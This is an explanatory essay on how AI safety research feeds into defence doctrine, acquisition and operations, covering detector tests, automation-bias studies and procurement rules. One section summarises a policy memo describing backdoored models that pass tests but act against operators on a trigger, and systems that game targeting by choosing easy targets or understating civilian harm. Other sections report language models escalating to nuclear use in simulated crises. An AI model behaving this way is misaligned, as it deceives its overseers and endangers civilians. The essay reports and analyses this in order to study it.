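# How AI Safety Research Reaches Defence Doctrine, Acquisition and Operations

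## Who decides in defence, who does the research, and what passes between them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan supplies, predict when equipment will break and pick out possible targets. AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail, mislead users or act outside their instructions, and how to prevent this. The people who could act on that research work in ministries, legislatures, purchasing offices and military headquarters, and each group does so through a different kind of document.

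The United States supplies most of the public record. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI-related investments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The US Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War since 2025, and some of its documents use that name. Its lead official for AI is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). The Deputy Secretary of Defense created the post in December 2021 to advise the Secretary and to speed up the adoption of AI, though giving frank advice about a technology is a different job from speeding up its adoption.

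### One finding and six decisions

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, studied an object detector, which is software that draws a box round each object in a picture and names it. Most of the team works at TNO, a Dutch applied-research organisation with a defence division. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged, and tested it on the seven types for which they could also find camouflaged pictures. They measured its performance by mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and rewards both the right name and a tight box. The detector scored 86.6 on photographs without camouflage and 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers (which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor).

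The vehicles were mostly still easy to see in close-ups taken from the ground, but the detector could no longer tell similar types apart. Six of the seven types share a barrel, turret, hull and tracks.

The team also had a partial remedy. They used an image-editing model to paint artificial camouflage onto a quarter of the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9 without lowering it on ordinary pictures. Some of that gain doesn't depend on the image-editing model, since drawing plain black bars across the training pictures was enough to reach 62.6. The recipe that did best overall did slightly worse on multi-spectral covers than no remedy (70.9 against 75.4), though the scores varied enough between runs that this may be noise. The direction of the main result seems reliable, but its size is less certain because the team used a single detector and a small set of pictures from the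 web, few of which resembled the view from a drone at long range.

Suppose a defence ministry takes the finding seriously. The Secretary of Defense could sign a policy directive, a standing order to the department's staff, requiring trials against concealed vehicles before any target-recognition software enters service. The officers who write doctrine, the published guidance on how a force fights, could warn planners to distrust the software when it identifies vehicles under netting. Congress could add a reporting requirement to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending.

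Research could also influence acquisition, in which a defence body sets requirements for a system, then contracts for, tests and accepts it. A programme office could require the supplier to reach a stated score on camouflaged vehicles that the supplier has never seen. Testers could add branches and netting to a test plan. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the US office that independently oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, could insist that they do.

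A brigade commander could instead order staff not to identify a vehicle from the software's output alone. This guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. The risk exists with any decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data or recommends options, including targets, while a person makes the formal decision.

The table below takes its times for directives from the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the instruction on how the department writes policy, and its times for doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025). The other rows describe general US practice, which has no comparable timetable.

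| Instrument | Who signs | How binding | Time to change | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Binds the whole department | 160–192 workdays for a new one, after drafting; 98–120 for a substantive change; 51 to cancel | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary; Congress, by statute |
| Joint doctrine manual | Usually the Joint Staff's director for joint force development; normally the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs for the first capstone volume | Commanders follow it unless exceptional circumstances justify a departure | Nominally 300 days for a revision, 100 for a limited change | The Joint Staff, after review by the doctrine community |
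| Statute | Congress passes it and the president signs | Binds the department and its Secretary | Usually at least one yearly NDAA cycle | Congress, by a later act |
| Contract requirement | The armed service sets the requirement; a contracting officer signs the contract | Binds the supplier once it is in the contract | No fixed period; a late change usually costs money | The contracting officer, by modifying or ending the contract |
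| Test plan | The service's test authorities; DOT&E as well for programmes under its oversight | Binds the testers; a poor result does not by itself stop a purchase | No fixed period; easiest before the trial begins | The officials who approved it |
| Commander's order | The commander | Binds subordinates under military law | Hours to days | The commander, a successor or a superior |

A new directive takes longer than the official 160 workdays, or seven to eight months, because the count starts only after the sponsoring office has finished its draft, and the instruction sets no time limit for drafting. A Secretary who wants to act faster can bypass this process by issuing a policy memorandum. The public cannot normally read these memoranda on the department's website, so outside researchers may not learn that the policy has changed.

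Doctrine is less open to outside proposals. Although anyone can report a spelling error, only members of the joint doctrine community, chiefly the Joint Staff, the services and the combatant commands, can propose a substantive change. Joint doctrine also describes capabilities that the force already has, so a weakness in a system still under development could at best be mentioned in the passages that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set aside for emerging practices and future challenges.

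According to an initial reading by the acquisition website AFACPO, guidance from January 2026 means that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, no longer validates the requirements that each service writes for itself. If that reading is right, a researcher who wants to influence those requirements now has to persuade several services instead of a single joint body.

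Because of these differences, different parts of a finding belong in different documents. The figure of 56.8 applies to one detector in one state of training, and the team that measured it changed it by 13 points with an image editor. A directive that quoted the figure could be out of date before anyone signed it. The duty to test against concealment lasts longer, so it can go in a directive, which the department expects to update or cancel within ten years. The pass mark belongs in a contract or a test plan, where officials can revise it for each system. Congress has already taken roughly this approach. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, section 226 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2022 required the department to review its uses of AI and to set performance objectives and metrics, leaving the choice of figures to the department.

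### Who does the research

Research bodies differ in who pays them, who chooses the question and who can withhold the results. The federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are the closest to the US government. Outside organisations run them under long-term agreements with a government sponsor. RAND runs several, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University is also an FFRDC. Legal rules give FFRDCs unusual access to government data in exchange for limits on their commercial work. University-affiliated research centres, such as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Georgia Tech Research Institute, have similar long-term ties to the US defence department. Britain does much of this work inside the Ministry of Defence, at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Researchers at these organisations can often see the important test data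 but often cannot publish them.

Independent think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and London's Royal United Services Institute choose most of their own questions and publish most of their answers, but they seldom have a weapon programme's test records. Independence is a matter of degree, since some think tanks take money from defence ministries or contractors.

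Government AI institutes are a newer kind of body. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are both part of civilian departments. Their main tool is the model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually run just before or after its release. They therefore get an early look at the commercial models that armed forces also buy, but they have no authority over what a defence ministry does with those models.

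The research teams at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI know their companies' models best, and the companies sell those models. A company can also act on a finding directly through a usage restriction, which forbids certain uses of its model. These restrictions can change quickly. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use and later lifted the ban, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard Kennedy School study group.

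Campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch also publish research, in support of the binding international rules on autonomous weapons that they already want. They are advocates, while an FFRDC is an adviser, but that doesn't make their evidence wrong.

People in research and defence often work together. Many outside experts sit on advisory boards, which are standing panels that advise a ministry but have no power to decide. Others write papers with people who work in defence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) was written mostly by Harvard neuroscientists, with a co-author from the US Army War College.

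### Safety research, Responsible AI and assurance

Defence officials often classify a result like the Dutch one differently than its authors would. In engineering assurance, which is an older field than safety research, an engineer gathers evidence that a particular system meets its specification under stated conditions. If the specification mentions only vehicles in the open, the Dutch detector could pass with its score of 86.6 without any error by the engineer, whereas a safety researcher would ask what the specification left out.

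Responsible AI is the US Defense Department's own name for its approach to safe, lawful and trustworthy AI. It began in 2020 with five ethical principles, which the Belfer Center lists as responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability. A 2022 strategy aimed to make AI systems ethical, reliable and subject to human oversight. An official applying the principles and strategy would ask who is responsible for the detector, what training its operators have had and whether they can switch it off. NATO adopted six similar principles in 2021, with lawfulness listed first. The US department redefined Responsible AI in January 2026, so what the term means in a document depends partly on the document's date. But in June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the 2022 strategy and did not mention the new definition.

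AI safety research and defence assurance overlap in testing. The reliability principle calls for assurance work, which means stating what a system is for and testing it across those uses. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, adds further testing requirements. The two fields differ on systems that mislead their users or act outside their instructions. Ordinary assurance rests on the assumption that a machine will behave in the field as it did on the test range. Some safety research exists because that assumption may be false for advanced AI models.

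### Where civilian AI safety work stops

Much of the public oversight of AI safety does not cover military use. The European Union's AI Act is the largest example. The Belfer Center points out that Article 2(3) excludes technology intended exclusively for military use. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public must still meet the Act's requirements for that model. But a military detector built only to recognise tanks is exempt, so no civilian regulator will check how well it detects tanks under camouflage netting.

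The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, is limited for a different reason. It covers general-purpose AI, and a detector for 15 vehicle types is not general-purpose. No global agreement on military AI fills the gap, and the existing frameworks overlap and are not binding.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also see a gap between defence officials and AI researchers. They argue that officials led the early efforts at regulation with little technical input and that researchers have been largely absent from the discussion since, while armed forces themselves worry that they lack the expertise to keep doctrine current. In their example, which is close to the Dutch one, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. However, their example is an illustration in a position paper, whereas the Dutch team ran an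 experiment.

The Dutch study also complicates their complaint, because it shows technical researchers inside a defence laboratory publishing on the same failure that the position paper describes. Civilian researchers do seem isolated, but those on a defence payroll seem much less so. The ministries are not solely responsible for this isolation. Researchers who come closer risk secrecy rules that limit what they may publish and with whom they may work. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count this among the harms of military AI, even as they urge fellow researchers to take part.

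### Three tests of usable advice

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues examined why some research changes decisions when most does not, focusing on science and technology for sustainable development. They concluded that such efforts are more likely to work when they raise credibility, salience and legitimacy together. Credibility is the soundness of the evidence and argument. Salience is relevance to the decision that somebody actually faces. Legitimacy is the belief, among those whom the advice affects, that the people who produced it were fair and took opposing interests into account.

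A scheme from environmental policy may not carry over to defence, where a superior can order compliance. It probably carries over better than one would expect from the chain of command, because an officer who thinks a rule is unfair can do only what it literally requires, and a supplier can contest a test.

The vehicle study is credible in its modest claim that camouflage degrades a detector of this kind, because the team repeated each experiment three times and published its methods and limits. Its relevance depends on the reader. A test planner can plan trials around the finding that foliage and netting degraded the detector far more than multi-spectral covers did. A programme manager buying a detector for drones learns much less, because the pictures were taken from the ground at close range.

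Legitimacy would become an issue as soon as a score decided a contract. A supplier whose product failed would ask who chose the vehicles and the netting, and whether a rival had seen the pictures beforehand. Suppliers could help design the test to address this, but they could then train for it, which would make the score weaker evidence. Making the test more relevant involves a similar trade-off, because a trial on classified drone footage would suit the programme manager far better than one on photographs from the web, but no outside researcher could check the result.

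## Turning a research finding into evidence for a particular decision

A research finding describes what happened in a study. An official has to decide, usually by a fixed date, about a different system used by different people in a different place. Somebody has to work out what the finding implies for that decision. If the researcher leaves this to the official, the official may do it badly or ignore the finding.

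### Four steps from finding to advice

An adviser starts by identifying the decision, who will make it and when, such as whether the programme manager should accept this detector in March. A goal like "make target recognition safer" leaves out all three. The date matters because testers can easily add camouflage netting to a trial while they are still planning it. The decision-maker matters because a programme manager cannot rewrite a directive.

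The adviser then restates the finding as a claim about that decision. The claim should leave out the scores from the Dutch study of camouflaged vehicles, because they don't apply to the programme manager's detector. The adviser could write that a detector that passes a test on vehicles in the open may still confuse vehicle types under netting, so the manager shouldn't accept it for both conditions based on that test alone.

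The third step is to compare the test with conditions in the field and say whether each difference would probably make the result better or worse. Without this, the official has reasons to doubt the result but no way to weigh them. A drone at long range would see less detail than the Dutch close-ups show, so the field result could well be worse. But a supplier with far more training data than the Dutch team might do better.

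Finally, the adviser states what result would change the advice. Here it could be a trial on drone footage in which the detector identified vehicles under netting about as well as uncovered ones. If the adviser writes this down in advance, the official can see which test is worth paying for and whether the adviser would give the same advice whatever the trial showed.

### Why a 95% detector can be wrong most of the time

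A comparison of laboratory results with field conditions has to include how common real targets are, which a laboratory score doesn't show. Suppose a drone's cameras pick up 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. The detector flags 95% of real targets (its sensitivity) and 5% of everything else (its false-positive rate).

It therefore flags 19 of the 20 targets and 49 of the 980 other objects. The commander sees 68 flags, of which only 19 (28%) are correct.

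A commander who had heard that the detector was "95% accurate" would probably expect about 65 of those 68 flags to be right. The laboratory figure is true, but it is the chance that the detector flags a target, and the commander needs the chance that a flagged object is a target. That chance depends on the base rate, which is the share of targets among all the objects. A laboratory test on equal numbers of targets and other objects won't show how much a low base rate reduces it.

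| Real targets per 1,000 objects | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because only 20 of the 69 flags the commander sees would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% instead would make about nine in ten flags correct. So a programme manager who can pay for only one improvement should usually choose fewer false alarms.

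An officer could rely heavily on the same detector when deciding where not to send a scarce reconnaissance drone, because only one of the 932 objects it doesn't flag is a real target. This calculation assumes that both error rates hold in the field. Camouflage would probably lower the sensitivity, and enemy decoys would raise the number of false alarms.

Human review could remove most of the false alarms, but only if the reviewer judges independently of the machine. If such a reviewer had the same error rates as the machine and checked all 68 flags, about 18 real targets and two or three false alarms would remain, so 88% of the remaining flags would be right. A reviewer who sees the same blurred image with the machine's answer already on the screen may repeat the machine's mistakes.

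### A memo that goes from failures to a named gap

That worry is central to *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that Pentagon policy has a gap because Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, does not cover decision-support systems.

US forces already rely on AI systems, most recently in the war with Iran. One of these systems, Palantir's Maven Smart System, reportedly includes Anthropic's model Claude.

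Then they set out how the systems could fail. An enemy might corrupt the training data, feed the system false sensor readings, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators' interests when a particular trigger appears. A system could also fail without any tampering. It might learn to select low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, or to give low estimates of civilian harm because its operators prefer them. It might also recommend escalation for tactical reasons and give too little weight to the political consequences. Its users may trust it too much and, over time, lose the skill to do the work themselves.

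Rosen and Anderson-Samways say officials have paid these systems little attention because a human still gives the order, so human judgment seems safe. They argue that the software has already shaped the choice before the human sees it. If they are right, the directive draws the line between weapons and advice in the wrong place.

The memo's main recommendation is to amend the directive. The new text would make a specific person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets and require operators to review every such target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. It would also require readable records of the system's reasoning and legal review of the software as a means or method of warfare. The other recommendations cover research and testing, purchasing standards and training.

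This advice is well aimed because a reader in the Pentagon can tell which document to change and who can approve the change. It also has an approximate deadline. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and the paper recommends that the department fund more testing before that framework is ready.

The memo is much weaker on the third and fourth steps. It acknowledges that the technical failures come from experiments and "could plausibly" affect military operations, but it doesn't compare those experiments with any fielded system or say what result would justify withdrawing a recommendation. It also infers a gap in policy from an omission in one directive. It doesn't examine other rules that might already cover some of this software, such as the law of war, targeting procedures and the department's Responsible AI guidance, so an official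 who wanted to refuse the amendment would start with those.

Two of its claims about failure do have experiments behind them: that operators over-trust the machine, and that language models escalate under time pressure.

### How often people follow bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their visible features and practised five times with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested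 or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

Readers can easily read too much into their curve. It measures reliance on AI, not how often AI misled people, because it counts every change of answer, including those where a person correctly dropped a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Participants also got barely more than half of their practice rounds right in a task with two possible answers, so many had good reason to take advice from almost anyone. The top end of the curve may be based on few people, since only 25 respondents correctly answered both of the survey's factual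 questions about AI.

A later experiment tested people closer to those a planner cares about. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they counted actual errors, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

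Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. These rates are low partly because they appear to include trials in which the AI was right, where following it couldn't have led anyone to a wrong answer. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. A planner should use these higher rates, though even they understate the risk to someone who starts with the right answer, because they also count people who already agreed with the wrong advice and so couldn't switch to it.

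Something other than military training might explain the gap. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, although the researchers adjusted for that.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is more doubtful than their other results. If the AI was right in about half of the trials, as the random design implies, people would have rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. It seems likelier that the count includes everyone who already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to change.

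Rejecting good advice is still dangerous. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. A rule that only taught operators to distrust the machine could therefore also lead to deaths.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, as extensively tested. Good training should produce this response if the testing was sound. But if the programme manager's detector had passed its trials only on vehicles in the open, well-trained officers who were told it was "tested" would also trust it on vehicles under netting.

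Neither experiment shows how often a tired targeting analyst will accept a false alarm. Participants worked alone with nothing at stake. They gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about systems that frame the choice first. The experiments also could not measure what happens when a system gives no alert and the operator fails to look. The advice was wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that reported more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. On balance, these differences suggest that the rate for a good system in daily use could be higher than 8%, but this evidence does not support a specific estimate.

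### Language models in simulated crises

The research on escalation uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional nations for 14 turns, with a single model playing all eight in each run. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

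All five models escalated early on. In a scenario with no conflict at the start, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. That training therefore appears to matter a great deal, and a ministry that removed or weakened it would have reason to worry. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and had no human players for comparison.

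In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions at rates that the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish from the experts'. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions.

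Telling a model that its whole team consisted of strict pacifists, or of "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference to what the team did, but telling it to write out the team's discussion before choosing made the choices more aggressive. A human team would surely be affected much more by its members' attitudes than by whether its discussion was written down.

Those models have since been superseded. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used much newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and a richer game. Two models led rival nuclear powers, and on each turn both chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. Over 21 games and 329 turns, each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

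Readers can easily confuse those rates with the 95% of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or moved to nuclear alert, which is not the same as using the weapons. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's rule for random accidents raised a lesser choice to that level.

Payne's most useful result for a planner is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two. There were also so few games that the 17% is probably a single game.

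A strong objection to using any of this as advice is that a simulated game doesn't predict how anyone will use a model in service. Payne's models played national leaders in a crisis that somebody had to win, whereas a model in a headquarters is more likely to summarise reports for a colonel, with several people between its output and any weapon. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may escalate because scholars of international relations write more about escalation than about de-escalation. If so, the games' results may partly reflect how the models' training data describes such crises.

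Because of this objection, the rates measured in a game can't be used to predict how often a system will recommend something in real use, so it would be wrong to tell a commander that an AI adviser will recommend nuclear use 86% of the time. The objection is much weaker against comparisons within a game. If a deadline or a change of procedure alters what a model recommends there, a planner has good reason to check whether it also alters what their own system recommends.

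Newer work focuses on this instability. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, altered the models' decisions. The benchmark therefore repeats each run, shuffles the order of the possible answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. A planner can use the same method without accepting any findings about simulated presidents. Running the same intelligence summary through a decision-support system 20 times, with small changes of wording, would show whether the recommended course of action stays the same. If it changes, staff shouldn't treat the recommendation from any single run as representative.

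### Does the memo's remedy follow?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that research in simulated nuclear crises has found "pronounced escalation bias under time-sensitive constraints" in frontier models. If they mean Payne's games, they overstate the result. GPT-5.2 fits the description very well, since its typical peak on the game's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Claude's was about 850 in both cases. The deadline was also part of the story, a turn after which the game ended. An analyst with two minutes to check a target faces a different kind of time pressure, which acts on the human.

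The larger difficulty is that the memo argues that operators defer to the machine and stop checking its work, but its remedy relies on operators checking every target at every stage. If the diagnosis is right, operators may sign off on a great many targets without scrutinising them much. One possible reply is that a named, accountable person will check more carefully than an anonymous one. That's plausible, but neither of the automation-bias experiments tested it.

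Careful review also takes staff time, which the memo doesn't estimate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven system to match, with 20 people, the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Commanders buy these systems to save staff. A rule that cancelled most of that saving would meet resistance, or quiet evasion, unless it applied only to the targets where a mistake would do the most harm.

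Simmons-Edler and colleagues would address the same gap by sorting systems by what they do, rather than adding a category to one directive. A system would get extra oversight if it depends on machine learning that brings AI-specific risks, such as misidentifying targets or degrading in unfamiliar places, and also contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a human is in the chain. This test would cover decision-support systems and future kinds of system without having to name them. But it would also cover a good deal of routine software in any targeting cell. No particular official is responsible for the rubric either, whereas an amendment to a directive has an obvious owner and a known procedure.

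The case for revisiting the directive is fairly strong because it rests mostly on how forces already use the software and very little on the size of any laboratory effect. The experiments better support a recommendation later in the memo, that the department should test these systems in realistic conditions, including time-pressured and escalation-prone ones. Such tests would provide the comparison with field conditions that the existing studies lack.

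### When the data are secret or belong to a supplier

An adviser often can't see the numbers that would settle a decision. The share of real targets in an area of operations and a detector's record of false alarms may be classified. A supplier may own the test results and treat the training data as a trade secret. Rivera and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem when they found that GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory of the models they tested and GPT-4 among the least. There was too little public information about how OpenAI had trained and safeguarded the two models to explain the difference. An official with the same information can't tell whether the next version will behave more like GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

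An adviser without access to the secret figures can still give conditional advice. For the earlier detector, with 20 real targets among 1,000 objects and a sensitivity of 95%, most flags are wrong once the false-positive rate exceeds about 1.9%. If there are only two targets per 1,000, that threshold drops to about 0.2%. A researcher can publish these thresholds, and an official who knows the secret figures can check them against the thresholds in a minute without telling the researcher anything.

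A ministry can also run the test itself, where its data is held. The code for all three crisis simulations was published online, so a ministry could rerun the games on a closed network with its own model and instructions. But the ministry would then control what anyone else learns about the results. The ministry and the researchers can reduce this problem by agreeing before the first run what the ministry will report, even if that is only whether the system passed a test they have agreed in writing.

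A third route is to use a researcher with clearance, perhaps from an FFRDC. This gives the official better evidence, but outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust. This route suits a decision about one system better than a general rule that legislators and allies will also want to examine.

The best time for an official to get information from a supplier is before the purchase, when the supplier still wants the sale. A single accuracy figure isn't worth much, so the official should ask how many real targets and how many other objects the test contained, and how many of each the system flagged. With these counts, the department can redo the base-rate calculation for the place where it will use the system. The supplier should also say which version it tested, since an update can make the result obsolete.

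Lamparth and colleagues argue that training a model on a ministry's own secret data makes some choices more likely and others less so, but doesn't guarantee what the model will do. Suppliers may offer such training as a solution to the problem, but a model trained on classified war plans still needs the same tests as any other. If nobody outside the supplier can run those tests, the adviser should tell the official that the public evidence can't settle the decision, and name the test record that could.

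## Commissioned studies, advisory boards, exercises and secondments

Researchers who need a defence ministry's test records usually have to work with the ministry rather than write to it from outside. The ministry may commission a study, put a question to an advisory board, send officials to a crisis exercise, or bring a researcher onto its staff for a year or two. Researchers and officials also used to meet easily at conferences, but the US Department of Defense has restricted its officials' attendance since July 2025. The more access a route gives researchers to secret material, the more control the ministry generally has over what they publish.

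### Studies by a federally funded centre

An FFRDC study usually starts when an official at the sponsoring department has a question and the money to fund research on it. The official and the centre agree on a project description, then the researchers collect data, brief the official as they go and write a draft. The centre's reviewers check the draft's quality, and the department checks it for secrets. A small study may take a few months and a large one more than a year, but the official often hears the main results well before the report is finished.

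The rules for these centres are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's main rulebook for buying goods and services. Under the current rewrite of that part, published online as *FAR Overhaul*, an FFRDC gets special access to government employees, facilities and data, including suppliers' proprietary data. In return, it must work objectively and independently, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and avoid organisational conflicts of interest, such as testing a ministry's vehicle detector while also selling detectors. It also must not use its access to compete with private companies, which gives suppliers some reason to share their data with it.

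A sponsoring agreement can last up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time. Before each extension, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre, whether somebody else could do the work, and whether the centre has stayed objective and independent. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides. The long term gives researchers some protection after an unwelcome report, but the agency that judges their independence may also be criticised in their reports.

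The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* bars the department from funding an FFRDC if one of the centre's trustees also sits on the board of a profit-making defence contractor, unless the department has approved the centre's conflict-of-interest policy for trustees. A director of an AI supplier can therefore be a trustee if the centre has an approved policy.

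An FFRDC can work for an organisation other than its sponsor only if the sponsor allows it and the work is not available from the private sector. A civilian body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could probably commission a study from a defence FFRDC on these terms.

Creating a new FFRDC for military AI safety would be slow. The sponsor would have to establish that existing sources can't meet the need, publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action, report to Congress and then wait 60 days before spending defence money on it. The sponsor would also need enough expertise of its own to evaluate the centre's work, which would be difficult if it wanted the centre because it lacked AI experts.

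Public access to a finished study depends on the department. Research contracts must require written reports, and agencies should share results with the rest of government and the private sector, but contracting officers must also follow security rules. In the Defense Department, the Defense Technical Information Center collects the reports, so a study without a public version can still reach officials well beyond the office that paid for it.

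### Which version of the rules applies

Since 1 February 2026, defence contracting officers have had to use a rewritten version of the federal rules on FFRDCs. Many descriptions of these centres still cite the older text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* dates the order requiring the change to 18 December 2025. The order stays in force until the department rescinds it or the government incorporates it into the permanent regulations.

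The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, adopted the rewrite earlier. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35*, its senior procurement executive, Koses (2025), described the FFRDC policies as retained with plain-language improvements. That's mostly right, but a law firm's comparison of the two texts, Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), shows changes that go a little further. The new text prohibits FFRDCs from using their privileged access to compete with companies, whereas the older one stated only that the government did not intend them to. The new text also drops profit-making organisations from its examples of outsiders whose work a sponsor might let an FFRDC accept. This isn't a ban, but it would give a cautious sponsor a reason to turn down an AI company.

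The wording of Part 35 could change again. The government began formal rulemaking in June 2026, but Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) does not list Part 35 in any of the four proposals it covers. The White House budget office (OMB, 2026) announced two more packages for the rest of the regulation. According to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, the proposed rule for Part 15, on negotiated contracts, differs from the interim text in some notable ways, so the final Part 35 may too. OMB also proposes reviewing the rules at least every four years with public input, which would give outside researchers a regular chance to comment.

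### Research that starts outside the department

Other researchers can apply for defence money through a broad agency announcement, in which an agency describes the research it wants and invites proposals. Scientific reviewers assess each proposal separately, and the agency chooses based on technical merit, importance to its programmes and available funds. These announcements can fund research and early development, but not the development of a specific system. A university team could therefore propose to study why camouflage defeats detectors, but not to run the acceptance test for one drone programme.

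A company or laboratory can also ask officials to discuss its own research results. Under the rewritten rules, officials should be willing to discuss a potential contractor's new idea if it comes from privately funded research, though the discussion does not commit the government to anything. An AI company that has found a weakness in its own model could raise it with officials this way before any contract exists.

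RAND's defence FFRDCs work for sponsors in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Army and the Air Force, while its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI starts its own projects and funds them from operating income and philanthropic gifts. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) The regulation allows both kinds of work because an FFRDC can be a separate unit of a larger organisation, and the ban on FFRDCs competing for federal contracts doesn't cover the parent's other work.

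Readers of a RAND report should therefore check who paid for it. RAND can normally publish a self-directed study without asking the department, although donors may still influence which questions it studies.

### From a 1958 study to a coded lock

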